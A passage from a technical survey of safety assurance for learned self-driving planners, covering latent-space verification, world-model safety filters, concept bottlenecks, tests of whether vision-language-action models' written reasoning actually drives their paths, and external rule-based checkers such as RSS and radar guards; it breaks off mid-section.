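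They then fit a linear map from the latent vectors of ResNet18, an image classifier, to CLIP's vectors. This allows requirements such as "if the network outputs 'truck', wheels are more strongly present than ears". The two strengths are cosines involving the same picture's vector, so its length cancels out and the comparison becomes a linear inequality. The part of the classifier after the cut is a single linear layer, and the solver takes only seconds.

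The requirements held only in small regions. When the researchers used the range of all vectors that the network classified as trucks, the solver found violations. Dividing the truck images into 11 groups with similar neuron patterns made the violations smaller. Every requirement held in two of the groups, but each of those groups covered only a single vector.

The map between the two networks is also imperfect. In one example, ResNet18 mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP classified the picture correctly, but it classified the mapped vector as a ship. A proof about wheels therefore applies to what the network's vector encodes, whether or not the picture contains wheels, and someone has to measure how often the vector and the picture disagree, as with γ. Mangal and colleagues validate their concepts statistically on pictures of ten everyday classes, but not on road scenes, where a requirement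 might concern a child half hidden between parked cars.

### Safety filters in a learned world model

The methods so far examine one image at a time, but a car can be doomed to crash well before it touches anything. The proof for cruise control handled this with invariant sets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compute a counterpart for latent vectors. They use a world model, a network that encodes camera images as a latent vector z and predicts the next vector z′ for each possible action. A classifier ℓ, trained on labelled images, gives a negative value when z shows a failure. The safety value of a vector is then

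V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over all actions of V(z′)}

A vector's value is negative if a failure has already happened or if no sequence of actions can prevent one. A safety filter allows a proposed action only if the predicted next vector has a value above a set threshold. Otherwise, it substitutes the safest action it can find.

Nobody can compute V exactly for a latent vector of 544 numbers, so the researchers approximate it by reinforcement learning. In one simulation, a car had to avoid a round obstacle, starting from 250 states in which this was possible. The filter that worked from images succeeded in 240, and one given the car's true position succeeded in 246. When a simulated robot arm lifted a block from between two others, a neighbouring block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it.

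These are good results for failures that are hard to describe with a formula, but they aren't proofs. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly computed V would give an assurance only within the robot's own "representation of the world". When they removed right turns from the training data, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) makes the corrections smoother, and *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user change the constraints during operation, but both methods still depend on what the latent vector contains.

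### Hazards that the latent vector omits

A layer inside the network may lack information about a hazard because the sensors never recorded it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a filter that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter failed in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary camera, but succeeded in all 20 when an infrared camera was added. The researchers also trained a model to predict the infrared image from the ordinary one. A filter using this model lifted the pan every time, but earlier and at more varied temperatures, because an ordinary image still shows very little about heat. Black ice would pose a similar problem for a car.

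A more cautious filter can compensate for missing information, but it also stops more harmless runs. In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the actions that caused one. Kim and colleagues tightened the filter's threshold until only 14% of the runs with a full bottle ended in a spill. The filter then stopped 82% of the harmless runs with an empty bottle, compared with 40% when the robot had a touch sensor.

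An encoder can also discard a visible hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a movable block that was visible in the camera images. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. A filter that read the planner's latent vector treated both scenes the same way in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116.

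A better filter on the same vector would not solve this, just as no planner can avoid a mattress if the encoder outputs the same vector as for an empty road. In the experiment the vectors did differ, but typically by only about a hundred-thousandth of the usual distance between scenes. A range monitor would not help either, because a vector that omits the block has ordinary values.

The problem also didn't show in the average error rate. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filter to accept about 2% of all dangerous pushes, and it did. But most of those pushes were dangerous because of the fixed walls, and the filter could infer that danger from the ball's position. It accepted 15% of the pushes that were dangerous because of the block.

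Adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped, since the resulting filter separated only 10% of the pairs. A separate encoder, trained on the safety labels alone, separated 86%. With its filter, the planner reached its goal in 72% of the runs in which that was possible, compared with 39% with the filter on the planner's own vector. These figures come from one maze and one world model. A second encoder can recover only image information that the first one discarded, so it would not have detected the hot wax.

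## Readable outputs from jointly trained networks

The Audi researchers trained their classifier to read an existing network. Developers can also train one network from the start both to plan a path and to output objects, a map or a written explanation. Several companies present this as a way to train everything jointly and still give engineers something to inspect. But a contract on the readable output proves something about the driving only if the planner depends on that output.

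### Output heads and bottlenecks

An output head is a group of layers that converts a latent vector z into readable values, such as a list of cars with their positions. Developers train the network on a weighted sum of losses:

total loss = path loss + w₁ × object loss + w₂ × map loss

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each readable output counts. The gradient of the object loss flows back through the head into the encoder, which therefore learns to keep the positions of cars in z. This gradient never reaches the planner's layers, so the object loss doesn't make the planner use those positions. If the planner reads only z, the object list is a side output, and developers can remove the head after training without changing how the car drives.

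In a bottleneck, the planner receives only the readable values. The network can still learn as a whole, because the gradient of the path loss flows back through the object list to the encoder. Researchers call such a network a concept bottleneck model, where a concept is any quantity that people understand, such as "close to a cyclist". A mixed design gives the planner both the object list and z.

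```
Side output

images --> encoder --> z --> planner --> path
                       |
                       +--> decoder --> object list

Bottleneck

images --> encoder --> z --> decoder --> object list --> planner --> path

Mixed design

images --> encoder --> z -------------------------> planner --> path
                       |                               ^
                       +--> decoder --> object list ---+
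```

### Which design the basic rule can use

Let M₁ be the planner and the vehicle, M₂ the layers that produce the object list, and A the assumption that every listed gap is within 2 m of the true gap. The premises of the basic rule are then that M₁ avoids collisions in any system that satisfies A, and that M₂ satisfies A.

With a bottleneck, engineers can check the two premises separately. They analyse the planner for every object list that A permits and test the perception layers by comparing listed gaps with measured ones.

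With a side output, the perception layers may well satisfy A, but the premise about the planner fails because the planner reads only the vector z. The premise must hold in any surroundings that satisfy A, including those where the list is correct but z is arbitrary.

Because the head computes the list from z, a correct list rules out some vectors, but usually not enough of them. Suppose z has two entries, and both equal the gap in metres on every training image. The head learns to read the first entry and the planner learns to read the second, and neither choice causes errors in training. Then, in low sun, the encoder outputs (50, 80) for a car 50 m ahead. The list gives the correct gap, but the planner acts as if it had 80 m. To exclude such cases, engineers would have to prove the planner safe for every z that yields a correct list, which is again a proof about the inside of the network.

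The mixed design has the same problem, because the planner may not use the list. The design supports the rule only if a correct list makes the path safe whatever z contains. Developers could enforce this by using the list to determine which paths are permitted and z only to choose among them. This is close to checking the finished path outside the network.

Even a bottleneck can let extra information through, which researchers call concept leakage. If the network passes on a cyclist probability of 0.7312, for example, joint training may have led it to encode something else in the later digits. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) treat a bottleneck as fully interpretable only if its developers have prevented such leaks.

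### Designs at Waymo, GM and Nvidia

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described the Waymo Foundation Model, a large network from which the company derives the smaller models in its cars. One encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. A second encoder, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, helps with rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road. Both feed a decoder that forecasts what other road users will do and generates maps and paths. The parts pass each other learned embeddings (latent vectors), and the error signal flows through all of them during training.

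The model also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Waymo lists three uses for these: checking the software's decisions on the road, running simulations and grading the driving during training. All three require the objects to be correct, but none requires the planner to use them. Waymo doesn't specify in the post whether the generated path depends on the objects or only on the embeddings.

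In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explained that the company prefers a few large models to many specialised modules because the modules had become impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo also rejects relying on a single black box, but its safeguard is a separate layer that checks each proposed path rather than a readable interface inside the network.

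General Motors describes a mixed design called "compound AI" (Agarwal, *Compound AI*, 2026). Shared encoders feed perception heads that output tracked objects and a map, and the path generator receives both these outputs and the embeddings. During training, rewards based on the perceived objects penalise collisions and boundary violations. This encourages the path to be consistent with the tracked objects but doesn't guarantee it.

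Agarwal, who directs onboard autonomy at GM, expects this structure to allow component-level testing and to make it clearer what went wrong after a failure, but gives no measurements. It is reasonable to expect component-level testing, since engineers can check the object list against measured positions. The list would only partly help explain failures. If it was correct but the path was dangerous, the fault may lie in the embedding or in how the planner used it, and engineers can't tell which from the list.

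Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and produces readable text and a path for the car. The model first writes briefly what the car should do and why. A separate decoder then generates the path from the network's internal values for the images, the car's recent motion and the text. This too is a mixed design, because the decoder can use information from the images that is not in the text. Nvidia suggests that the text could support safety checks during driving, which would work only if the text and the path agree.

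### Do the displayed objects affect the plan?

The simplest way to test whether a planner depends on the readable outputs is to remove them. In the research system PARA-Drive, the planner runs independently of the heads for objects and maps. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) cites PARA-Drive's experiments as evidence that planning is more sensitive to some upstream outputs than to others, so developers can remove certain modules and preserve driving performance.

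Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) built on PARA-Drive in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*. They kept only the object head, to help train the encoder, and dropped the others because these hadn't demonstrably improved the driving in early tests. *MAP* (2025) similarly criticises earlier end-to-end planners for either underusing their decoded maps or leaving the maps' role unexamined. An engineer who looks at such a map may learn what the encoder has recorded about the road, but not why the car turned.

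*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) presents a planner that receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so researchers can easily measure an object's effect by moving, adding or deleting it and observing how the path changes. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tested this planner in the CARLA simulator with a single mailbox on the centre line. The car swerved widely, even though the mailbox didn't block its path. The planner was already known to overreact to the traffic cones in CARLA's construction scenes, and the mailbox was in a similar position.

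So the listed objects determine this plan, even when the plan is wrong. This is useful for a safety argument because the list was correct, so the fault lies in the planner. Engineers can reproduce the fault by entering one mailbox in a list. If the list were only a side output, anything in the images could have caused the same swerve.

Mixed designs fall somewhere in between, and Debot and Marra propose a way to measure where. They run the network twice on each input, once normally and once after replacing the latent side channel with a value that doesn't depend on the input. The share of inputs on which the two runs agree is the Sidechannel Independence Score. For 1,000 random test inputs, the inequality they use puts the true score within 4.3 percentage points of the measured one at 95% confidence. (They print a margin of 2 points, which the formula doesn't support.)

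They tested this on photographs of faces and on adding handwritten digits. Networks trained only for accuracy relied significantly on the side channel, even in the digit task, where the readable concepts contain all the information needed. A penalty for disagreement between the two runs reduced this reliance. In one simple network that judged whether a face looked young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

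Driving is much harder than either task, but the result suggests that a planner with access to z will use it whether or not it needs to. A score as high as 99% would not be enough for a proof either, because the side channel would still change the decision for one input in a hundred, and those inputs may be the unusual scenes that matter most.

### A concept bottleneck on a real car

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional put a concept bottleneck into a working car. They started with a planner that generates candidate paths, scores each one for how closely it resembles human driving, and selects the best. They replaced the final scoring layer with a classifier for named situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and a new layer that computes the score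 from the classifier's outputs alone. They trained only the two new layers, to recognise the situations and to select the same paths as the original planner.

In simulation, the driving metrics changed by less than 1%. On a closed course and a private lot, the displayed concepts showed that several of the safety driver's guesses were wrong. For example, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the car stopped, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

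In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, because it lacked suitable inputs for cyclists. The car's rule-based backup stopped it each time. The perception system had detected the cyclist, so an ordinary display of detected objects would have looked reassuring. The concept display was more informative because the planner used the values it showed to choose a path.

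This is good evidence that a bottleneck can explain a planner's choices, but it wouldn't support a contract on the concepts. On average, only 23% of the classifier's positive labels were correct, and it detected 77% of the situations it should have labeled positive. If the concepts are so often wrong and the driving hardly changes, their values probably carry information that their names don't describe. The classifier also assigns values to each candidate path separately, and the ranking depends on small differences between those values. No tester can measure the true value of "approaching stopped vehicle" for the seventh candidate. The bottleneck also comes after the network has generated the candidates, so it can't help if all of them are dangerous.

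An output can be readable without having a true value, as another recent planner shows. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) train a network to assign a cost to each path the car could physically follow, then build the plan from those costs. An engineer can see which paths the network gave high costs. But nobody can measure the correct cost of a path on the road as they would measure a gap, so a contract would have to refer to something else.

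### Written reasoning and the planned path

Suppose a car displays "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" and then slows down. The sentence may have caused the braking, or the images may have caused both. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that write out their reasoning, points out that some designs generate the text and the path from shared visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the text.

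Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this by training versions of the same model with different information. They built about 50,000 examples from recorded drives. GPT-4.1, which could see the human driver's actual path, wrote the reasoning. They scored each version's planning over three seconds out of 100. "Motion and route data" here means the car's speed, recent path and destination. In the closed-loop test, the planned path moved the simulated car, but other vehicles didn't react to it.

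| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, motion and route data | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Without reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| With reasoning, but a contradictory decision swapped in | 92.39 | 92.17 |
| With images and reasoning, but no motion or route data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Neither the reasoning nor the images made a visible difference. Song and colleagues conclude that the text is a by-product and that the model plans mainly by extending its recent motion. They also mirrored the sideways part of the recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre also reversed, but in every sample they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the original one.

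One model in the table scores 92.92 without any images, so speed and recent path are enough to predict most of these three-second stretches. The test therefore can't show whether reasoning would help in scenes where the right path depends on what the driver sees.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the model and the scene fixed, edited the text the model had written, and measured how far the planned path moved. Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shift over the whole path, in metres. The last column shows how often the path planned with unedited text ended on the side, left or right, that the text had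 announced.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path matched stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA and ORION react more to missing text than to text with a different meaning, though ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 reacts to the meaning, but its largest shift is only 19% of the shift from blanking the cameras. The endpoint of its path moved by 2.1 m on average. By comparison, after six seconds, a car that brakes gently to a stop from 10 m/s is about 40 m behind one that keeps driving at that speed, though many of the edits called for a much milder change.

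AutoVLA's path can agree with its stated decision without depending much on it. The path matched the announced side in 89% of cases, but rewriting the decision shifted the path only a tenth as much as blanking the cameras did. The agreement may come partly from the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives as input, since an instruction to turn left could produce both the sentence and the turn. A monitor that compared the text with the path would find few conflicts, even though a contract on the text wouldn't bind the planner.

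The two Alpamayo models ended up on the side they announced about as often as expected by chance. This test probably understates how well their text matches their driving, because the text often announces a small nudge, and a car that nudges left on a road that bends right still ends up on the right. Even so, Alpamayo-1.5's median endpoint differed by only 1 cm between scenes where it announced left and scenes where it announced right.

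Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to erase the object named in the text as the reason for the manoeuvre, in 104 to 164 cases per model, and reran three of the models. The new text consistently omitted the object, which suggests that the models base their descriptions on the images. The path didn't always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, while its path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

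A planner that depends only weakly on the text can still drive safely. If someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path is clear" while the pedestrian is still in the image, a safe planner should ignore the sentence. However, engineers can't use the sentence as the assumption in a proof about such a planner.

### Training the text and the path to agree

Nvidia had already found that the two can drift apart. For *Alpamayo-R1*, its researchers converted each planned path into simple manoeuvres, extracted the intended manoeuvre from the text, and counted a match if both steering and speed agreed. They tried several rewards on a small version of the model:

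| Training | Quality of reasoning (0 to 5) | Text and path agree | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for agreement | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good reasoning improved the text but made it agree less with the path. A developer who judged the explanations only by reading them would have chosen a model whose text matched its driving less often. The reward for agreement fixed much of this mismatch, but the agreement score uses the same matching rule as the reward and doesn't test whether the text causes the path.

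The later experiment offers some evidence that such training can strengthen the causal link. According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference between Alpamayo-1.5 and the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested is that Alpamayo-1.5 had additional reinforcement learning. When they replaced the decision with one from another scene, the path shifted by 0.48 m in Alpamayo-1.5 and by 0.07 m in Alpamayo-R1.

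Nvidia also reports that reasoning improves the driving, which seems to conflict with the results of Song and colleagues. The average error of the best of six planned paths fell from 0.99 m to 0.87 m in difficult recorded scenes, and the share of 75 simulated scenarios in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Both findings can be true, because Nvidia chose scenes in which the right action depends on more than recent motion. Learning to write explanations may also improve the layers that the text and the path share, much as an object head improves an encoder, even if the explanation has little influence while the car drives.

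In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about which objects in a scene affect the car, and compared each model's share of correct answers with the error of its planned paths. The correlation was −0.1, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. When they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's explanations with contradictory ones, its path didn't change at all, but they tried this on only one scene. In their larger experiment, Manalu and colleagues found that the text has a small effect.

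### The price in driving performance

A bottleneck would settle whether the planner uses the readable output, but it can make the driving worse. In the DriveAdapter experiments, the car drove far worse from a predicted map than from a predicted latent vector. *Accelerating Online Mapping and Behavior Prediction via Direct BEV Feature Attention* (2024) found a smaller effect when forecasting the movements of other road users. Forecasts made directly from the latent grid were up to 29% more accurate than those made from a decoded map, and up to 73% faster to compute. These are the best results among several combinations of methods, and the researchers concede that using the grid directly may make a forecast harder to explain.

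Other readable planners lose little or no performance. The concept bottleneck in Motional's car changed the driving metrics by less than 1%, though leakage may have helped keep the change small. PlanT 2.0 achieved state-of-the-art results on three CARLA benchmarks using only object lists as input. The cost-based planner of Abouelazm and colleagues had fewer collisions than most planners that output a path directly, and it matched human drivers' paths about as closely.

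The loss in driving score therefore seems to depend on how accurate the readable values are and on what they leave out. Where the values are inaccurate, as DriveAdapter's predicted maps were, developers can train the planner on the imperfect values it will receive in use. They can reduce the loss from missing information by adding fields to the list, such as "hazard lights on" and "door open" for the stopped car. Each new field needs labelled training images and its own contract, so improving the driving score this way requires more labelling and testing.

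More information doesn't always help the planner, either. Holtz and colleagues varied how much of the latent grid their planner received and tested it on 220 short routes in CARLA. With all 10,000 cells, the planner completed 36% of the routes successfully. When they removed the cells furthest to the left and right and merged the rest in blocks of 16, which left 375 vectors, the success rate rose to 57%. With 240 vectors, it fell to 41%.

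Their explanation is that a planner with the full grid memorises irrelevant landmarks from the training drives. Without the compression, the planner gave strong weight to distant places that were often hidden or unrelated to the route. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) reports a related problem in other end-to-end models, whose decisions often depended on learned correlations with no causal basis. Correcting for this produced safer paths.

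So a narrow interface can improve the driving, which weakens the argument that any bottleneck must harm it. But the 375 vectors are still latent, so they are no easier to write a contract for than the original 10,000. The experiment also doesn't show how well the planner would drive from a readable list of similar size.

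## Checking the planned motion outside the network

An end-to-end planner outputs a path in metres and seconds, whatever its layers pass to each other. Engineers can therefore treat the whole network as one untrusted module and write the contract for its output. A small conventional program, the checker, compares each path or command with explicit limits and replaces any that breaks them. If the checker works, the vehicle stays within those limits whatever the network outputs, so engineers do not have to prove anything about the network.

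### The nominal controller and the safety controller

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) splits the driving software into three parts. A nominal controller, which may be any algorithm, requests an acceleration. A safety controller passes the request on if it is safe and otherwise brakes fully. Situation assessment supplies a critical position by which the car must have stopped, such as a stop line or the rear of a stationary vehicle.

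In the simplest version, the safety controller allows for the worst the nominal controller could do before the next check. If the car's speed is v, the checks are at most T seconds apart, the nominal controller can accelerate at up to a, and full braking is b, the car needs

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b

to stop. At 20 m/s, with T = 0.1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 8 m/s², this comes to 27.5 m. As long as the critical position is at least that far away, the network can request any acceleration within its limits. At the first check that finds less, the safety controller brakes. The previous check has ensured that the car still has its bare stopping distance, v²/2b, which is 25 m at this speed.

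Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that control physical motion. The theorem has the form

start → [(surroundings; controller; motion)*] goal

which means that if the start condition holds, the goal holds after every possible run of the loop. In each round, the surroundings supply a critical position and a nominal request, the controller decides, and the car moves for up to T seconds. The request may be any number within the limits, so a single proof covers every nominal controller, including a neural network. The proof relies on an invariant, that the distance to the critical position is at least v²/2b. With the theorem prover KeYmaera X, Selvaraj and colleagues showed that the invariant holds at the start, that each round preserves it, and that it implies the goal.

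A less cautious version uses the actual request in place of the worst one, but the obvious formula for it is wrong when the car stops before the cycle ends. Suppose the car is moving at 1 m/s, T is 1 s, b is 5 m/s² and the network requests braking at 2 m/s². The formula gives 0.1 m, but the car needs 0.25 m to stop at that rate. The formula treats the car as stopping halfway through the cycle and then rolling backwards. Selvaraj and colleagues handle this case separately, and note that the faulty formula would pass if the model tested the car's position only at the end of each full cycle.

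The theorem covers motion within one lane, for a car that follows the acceleration request exactly and never rolls backwards. It also requires situation assessment to supply a critical position at least v²/2b away. A module that reported every road as clear would meet this requirement, so engineers must also show that no real obstacle is nearer than the reported position. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the requirement fails even when perception detects the pedestrian at once.

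### A safe distance that depends on other drivers

Treating every vehicle ahead as if it could stop dead would make for very large gaps. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the company Mobileye, assumes that the vehicle ahead also needs some distance to stop. The minimum gap is

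d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/2b − v_f²/2B

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the most the front car will brake. A negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes, reaching 21 m/s, and another 55.1 m while braking. The front car covers 25 m while it stops, so the minimum safe gap is 40.4 m. If the gap falls below that, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after its response time, until the gap is safe again. An induction over time shows that a car that does this never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) checks the argument by machine, again with KeYmaera X. It also derives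 monitors that compare measured motion with the model to detect when the proof doesn't apply.

The formula is itself a contract between road users. The rear driver assumes that the front driver will brake at no more than 8 m/s² and guarantees not to hit the front car. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops after 20 m and the rear car hits it at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). A higher B makes the assumption safer but lengthens the gap, up to 65.4 m if the front car might stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values such as B. They also chose the rules so that a car can work out its required response to each other vehicle separately and follow the strictest one, without analysing all the traffic jointly.

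RSS aims to ensure that the automated car never causes a crash. Other cars can still hit it, for example by swerving into it when it is boxed in on a motorway and can't get away. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no crashes, but the proof for a single car covers only crashes that would be its own fault.

### Enforcing traffic law on a planned path

A checker can enforce traffic laws as well as distances. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) repairs planned paths that are about to break Chinese traffic law. It expresses each rule in signal temporal logic, which gives every path a number for how far it is from a violation. If the number falls below a threshold, the program finds the earliest point responsible, computes which quantity to change to raise the number fastest, and changes that quantity. In one example, the car would have ended up 0.75 m past the stop line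 at a red light, so the program moves the position planned for two seconds earlier back by 7.7 m.

They tested this in simulation on Apollo, a modular open-source driving stack, at junctions chosen because Apollo broke the traffic-light rules there. The table gives the number of lawful runs out of 100:

| Junction | Apollo alone | Best threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 81 |
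| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 24 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 39 |

Each check took less than 2.5 ms on average. With the highest threshold, the program repaired paths that needed no repair, and at the T-junction the car did worse than without the program. Much of the improvement at the other two junctions has little to do with collisions, because Apollo had broken the law there by hesitating at a green light. Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensor data, and their method changes points on the path without modelling how speed and position depend on each other. It therefore doesn't prove that the repaired path is lawful or drivable, though it often enforces the law.

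### The positions of Aurora and Wayve

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, builds its rules into the choice of path. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes a design in which, many times a second, one part of the software proposes many paths that the truck could physically follow and another part ranks them. The ranking is mostly learned from expert human driving, but it also enforces fixed rules that Aurora calls invariants, such as staying on the roadway. If a rule excludes the best-ranked path, the next one is already available, whereas a checker that receives only one path can often do nothing but brake.

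Aurora combines written rules with learning and calls the approach "Verifiable AI". Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, argues that engineers should write down the clear rules in the traffic code, such as stopping at red lights, instead of hoping that a network learns them. For questions without a clear rule, such as whether to take a small gap when changing lanes, Aurora's truck relies on learning. Urmson expects developers of purely end-to-end systems to eventually add ad hoc patches to the output.

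In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, Hawke, E and colleagues at Wayve (2021) wanted to replace most of the traditional stack with a learned driver, and argued that this didn't rule out a safety case. They proposed surrounding the network with readable, redundant methods that could each prevent a specific kind of failure, though none of them could drive. When the network was uncertain, a simpler system could take over and stop the car. They argued this briefly and reported no experiment.

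The two companies disagree about what information such rules need. Bagnell points out that engineers can write "don't depart the roadway" only if the software represents the roadway in a meaningful way, and in *AI Transparency* (2024) presents readable internal predictions as the basis of Aurora's design. Hawke and colleagues regard hand-made categories as a weakness of the traditional stack and give the example of a pedestrian walking a bicycle. A readable checker also needs a representation of the road, and it has the same weakness if that representation is based on a list of object classes.

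### Where the checker gets its obstacles

In the basic rule, M₁ is now the checker, the brakes and the vehicle, M₂ is whatever reports the obstacles, and the assumption A is that the report is correct. The proof no longer involves the planner, but it still needs a perception contract for M₂, and perception errors can still cause crashes. In the RSS example, suppose the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s but the checker receives a value of 20 m/s. The checker then accepts a gap of 40.4 m when the safe gap is 51.3 m, and if the car ahead brakes fully, the impact speed can reach 9.4 m/s (34 km/h).

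The report can come from three sources:

| Source | What the checker can catch | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Objects decoded from the planner's own network | A path that runs into a listed object | Objects that the shared encoder failed to represent |
| A separate perception system | Also objects that the planner's network missed | Objects that both systems find hard |
| Radar or lidar returns | Solid objects of any kind | Traffic lights, lane markings and anything that returns no clear echo |

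Decoding a list of objects adds almost no computation. If a checker compares the planned motion with that list, a correct list affects the driving even when the planner ignores or misuses it. This doesn't help when the encoder has lost the obstacle, because the obstacle is then missing from the information that both the planner and the checker receive.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that adds radar speeds to the detections of the end-to-end agent TFv6. In parallel, the guard treats any radar echo near the planned path as a solid object, whatever its class, and applies the stricter of the two results. In one simulated scene, TFv6 accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road. The camera-based detections missed the wall, but the radar channel triggered the brakes.

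Raw echoes are useful only if the checker can ignore most of them, such as those from parked cars and roadside objects. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues check only the echoes within a corridor around the network's planned path. They narrow the corridor when the path swings around an obstacle, so that the checker doesn't block a sensible detour. The checker then depends on the planner's estimate that there is room to pass.

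### Common causes and false alarms

A common-cause failure occurs when the planner and the checker both fail from the same cause. A shared encoder is the most obvious source, but two separate networks can also fail together because of a dirty camera, low sun, the same gaps in their training data or the same wrong value for the road's friction.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the planner's perception and the checker's each miss a dangerous obstacle once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both occur in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If 1% of the planner's failures have a cause that also makes the checker fail, both fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often.

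This also affects how much testing is needed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one fatality per billion hours of driving, which would take about a billion hours to show directly. They argue that redundant sensing systems, each validated separately, reduce this to the order of 100,000 hours of recorded data. But in the invented example, each system would fail about once in 100,000 hours, so that much data is far too little to measure how often the systems fail together.

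Adding a source to catch more obstacles also causes more false alarms. If a checker runs ten times a second and wrongly brakes once in a million checks, the car makes an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours. Developers can require an obstacle to persist before the car brakes, but the wait counts as response time. One extra second raises the safe distance in the RSS example from 40 m to 73 m. Uber accepted this trade-off with the one-second delay in the Tempe car.

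Another option is to give the safety layer more context. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a safety layer that received lane information from the learned layer made significantly fewer emergency stops. It could tell that some obstacles were outside the car's lane, and often only released the throttle. But the two layers then share a possible source of error again, so developers have to make sure that incorrect lane information can't cause the safety layer to dismiss a real obstacle.

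### Results with end-to-end planners

Two studies from 2026 put checkers around trained planners without retraining them. Both used Fail2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator with 100 pairs of short routes. In each pair, the car meets the same hazard once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones.

With the guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, the share of unfamiliar routes that TFv6 completed successfully rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% to 3.0% of routes, and collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. However, the share of routes with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more runs timed out. On familiar routes, where TFv6 already drove well, the success rate fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%.

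*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows how much depends on the checker's knowledge of the scene. The researchers added parts one at a time to the end-to-end planner SparseDriveV2. The figures are averages over familiar and unfamiliar routes:

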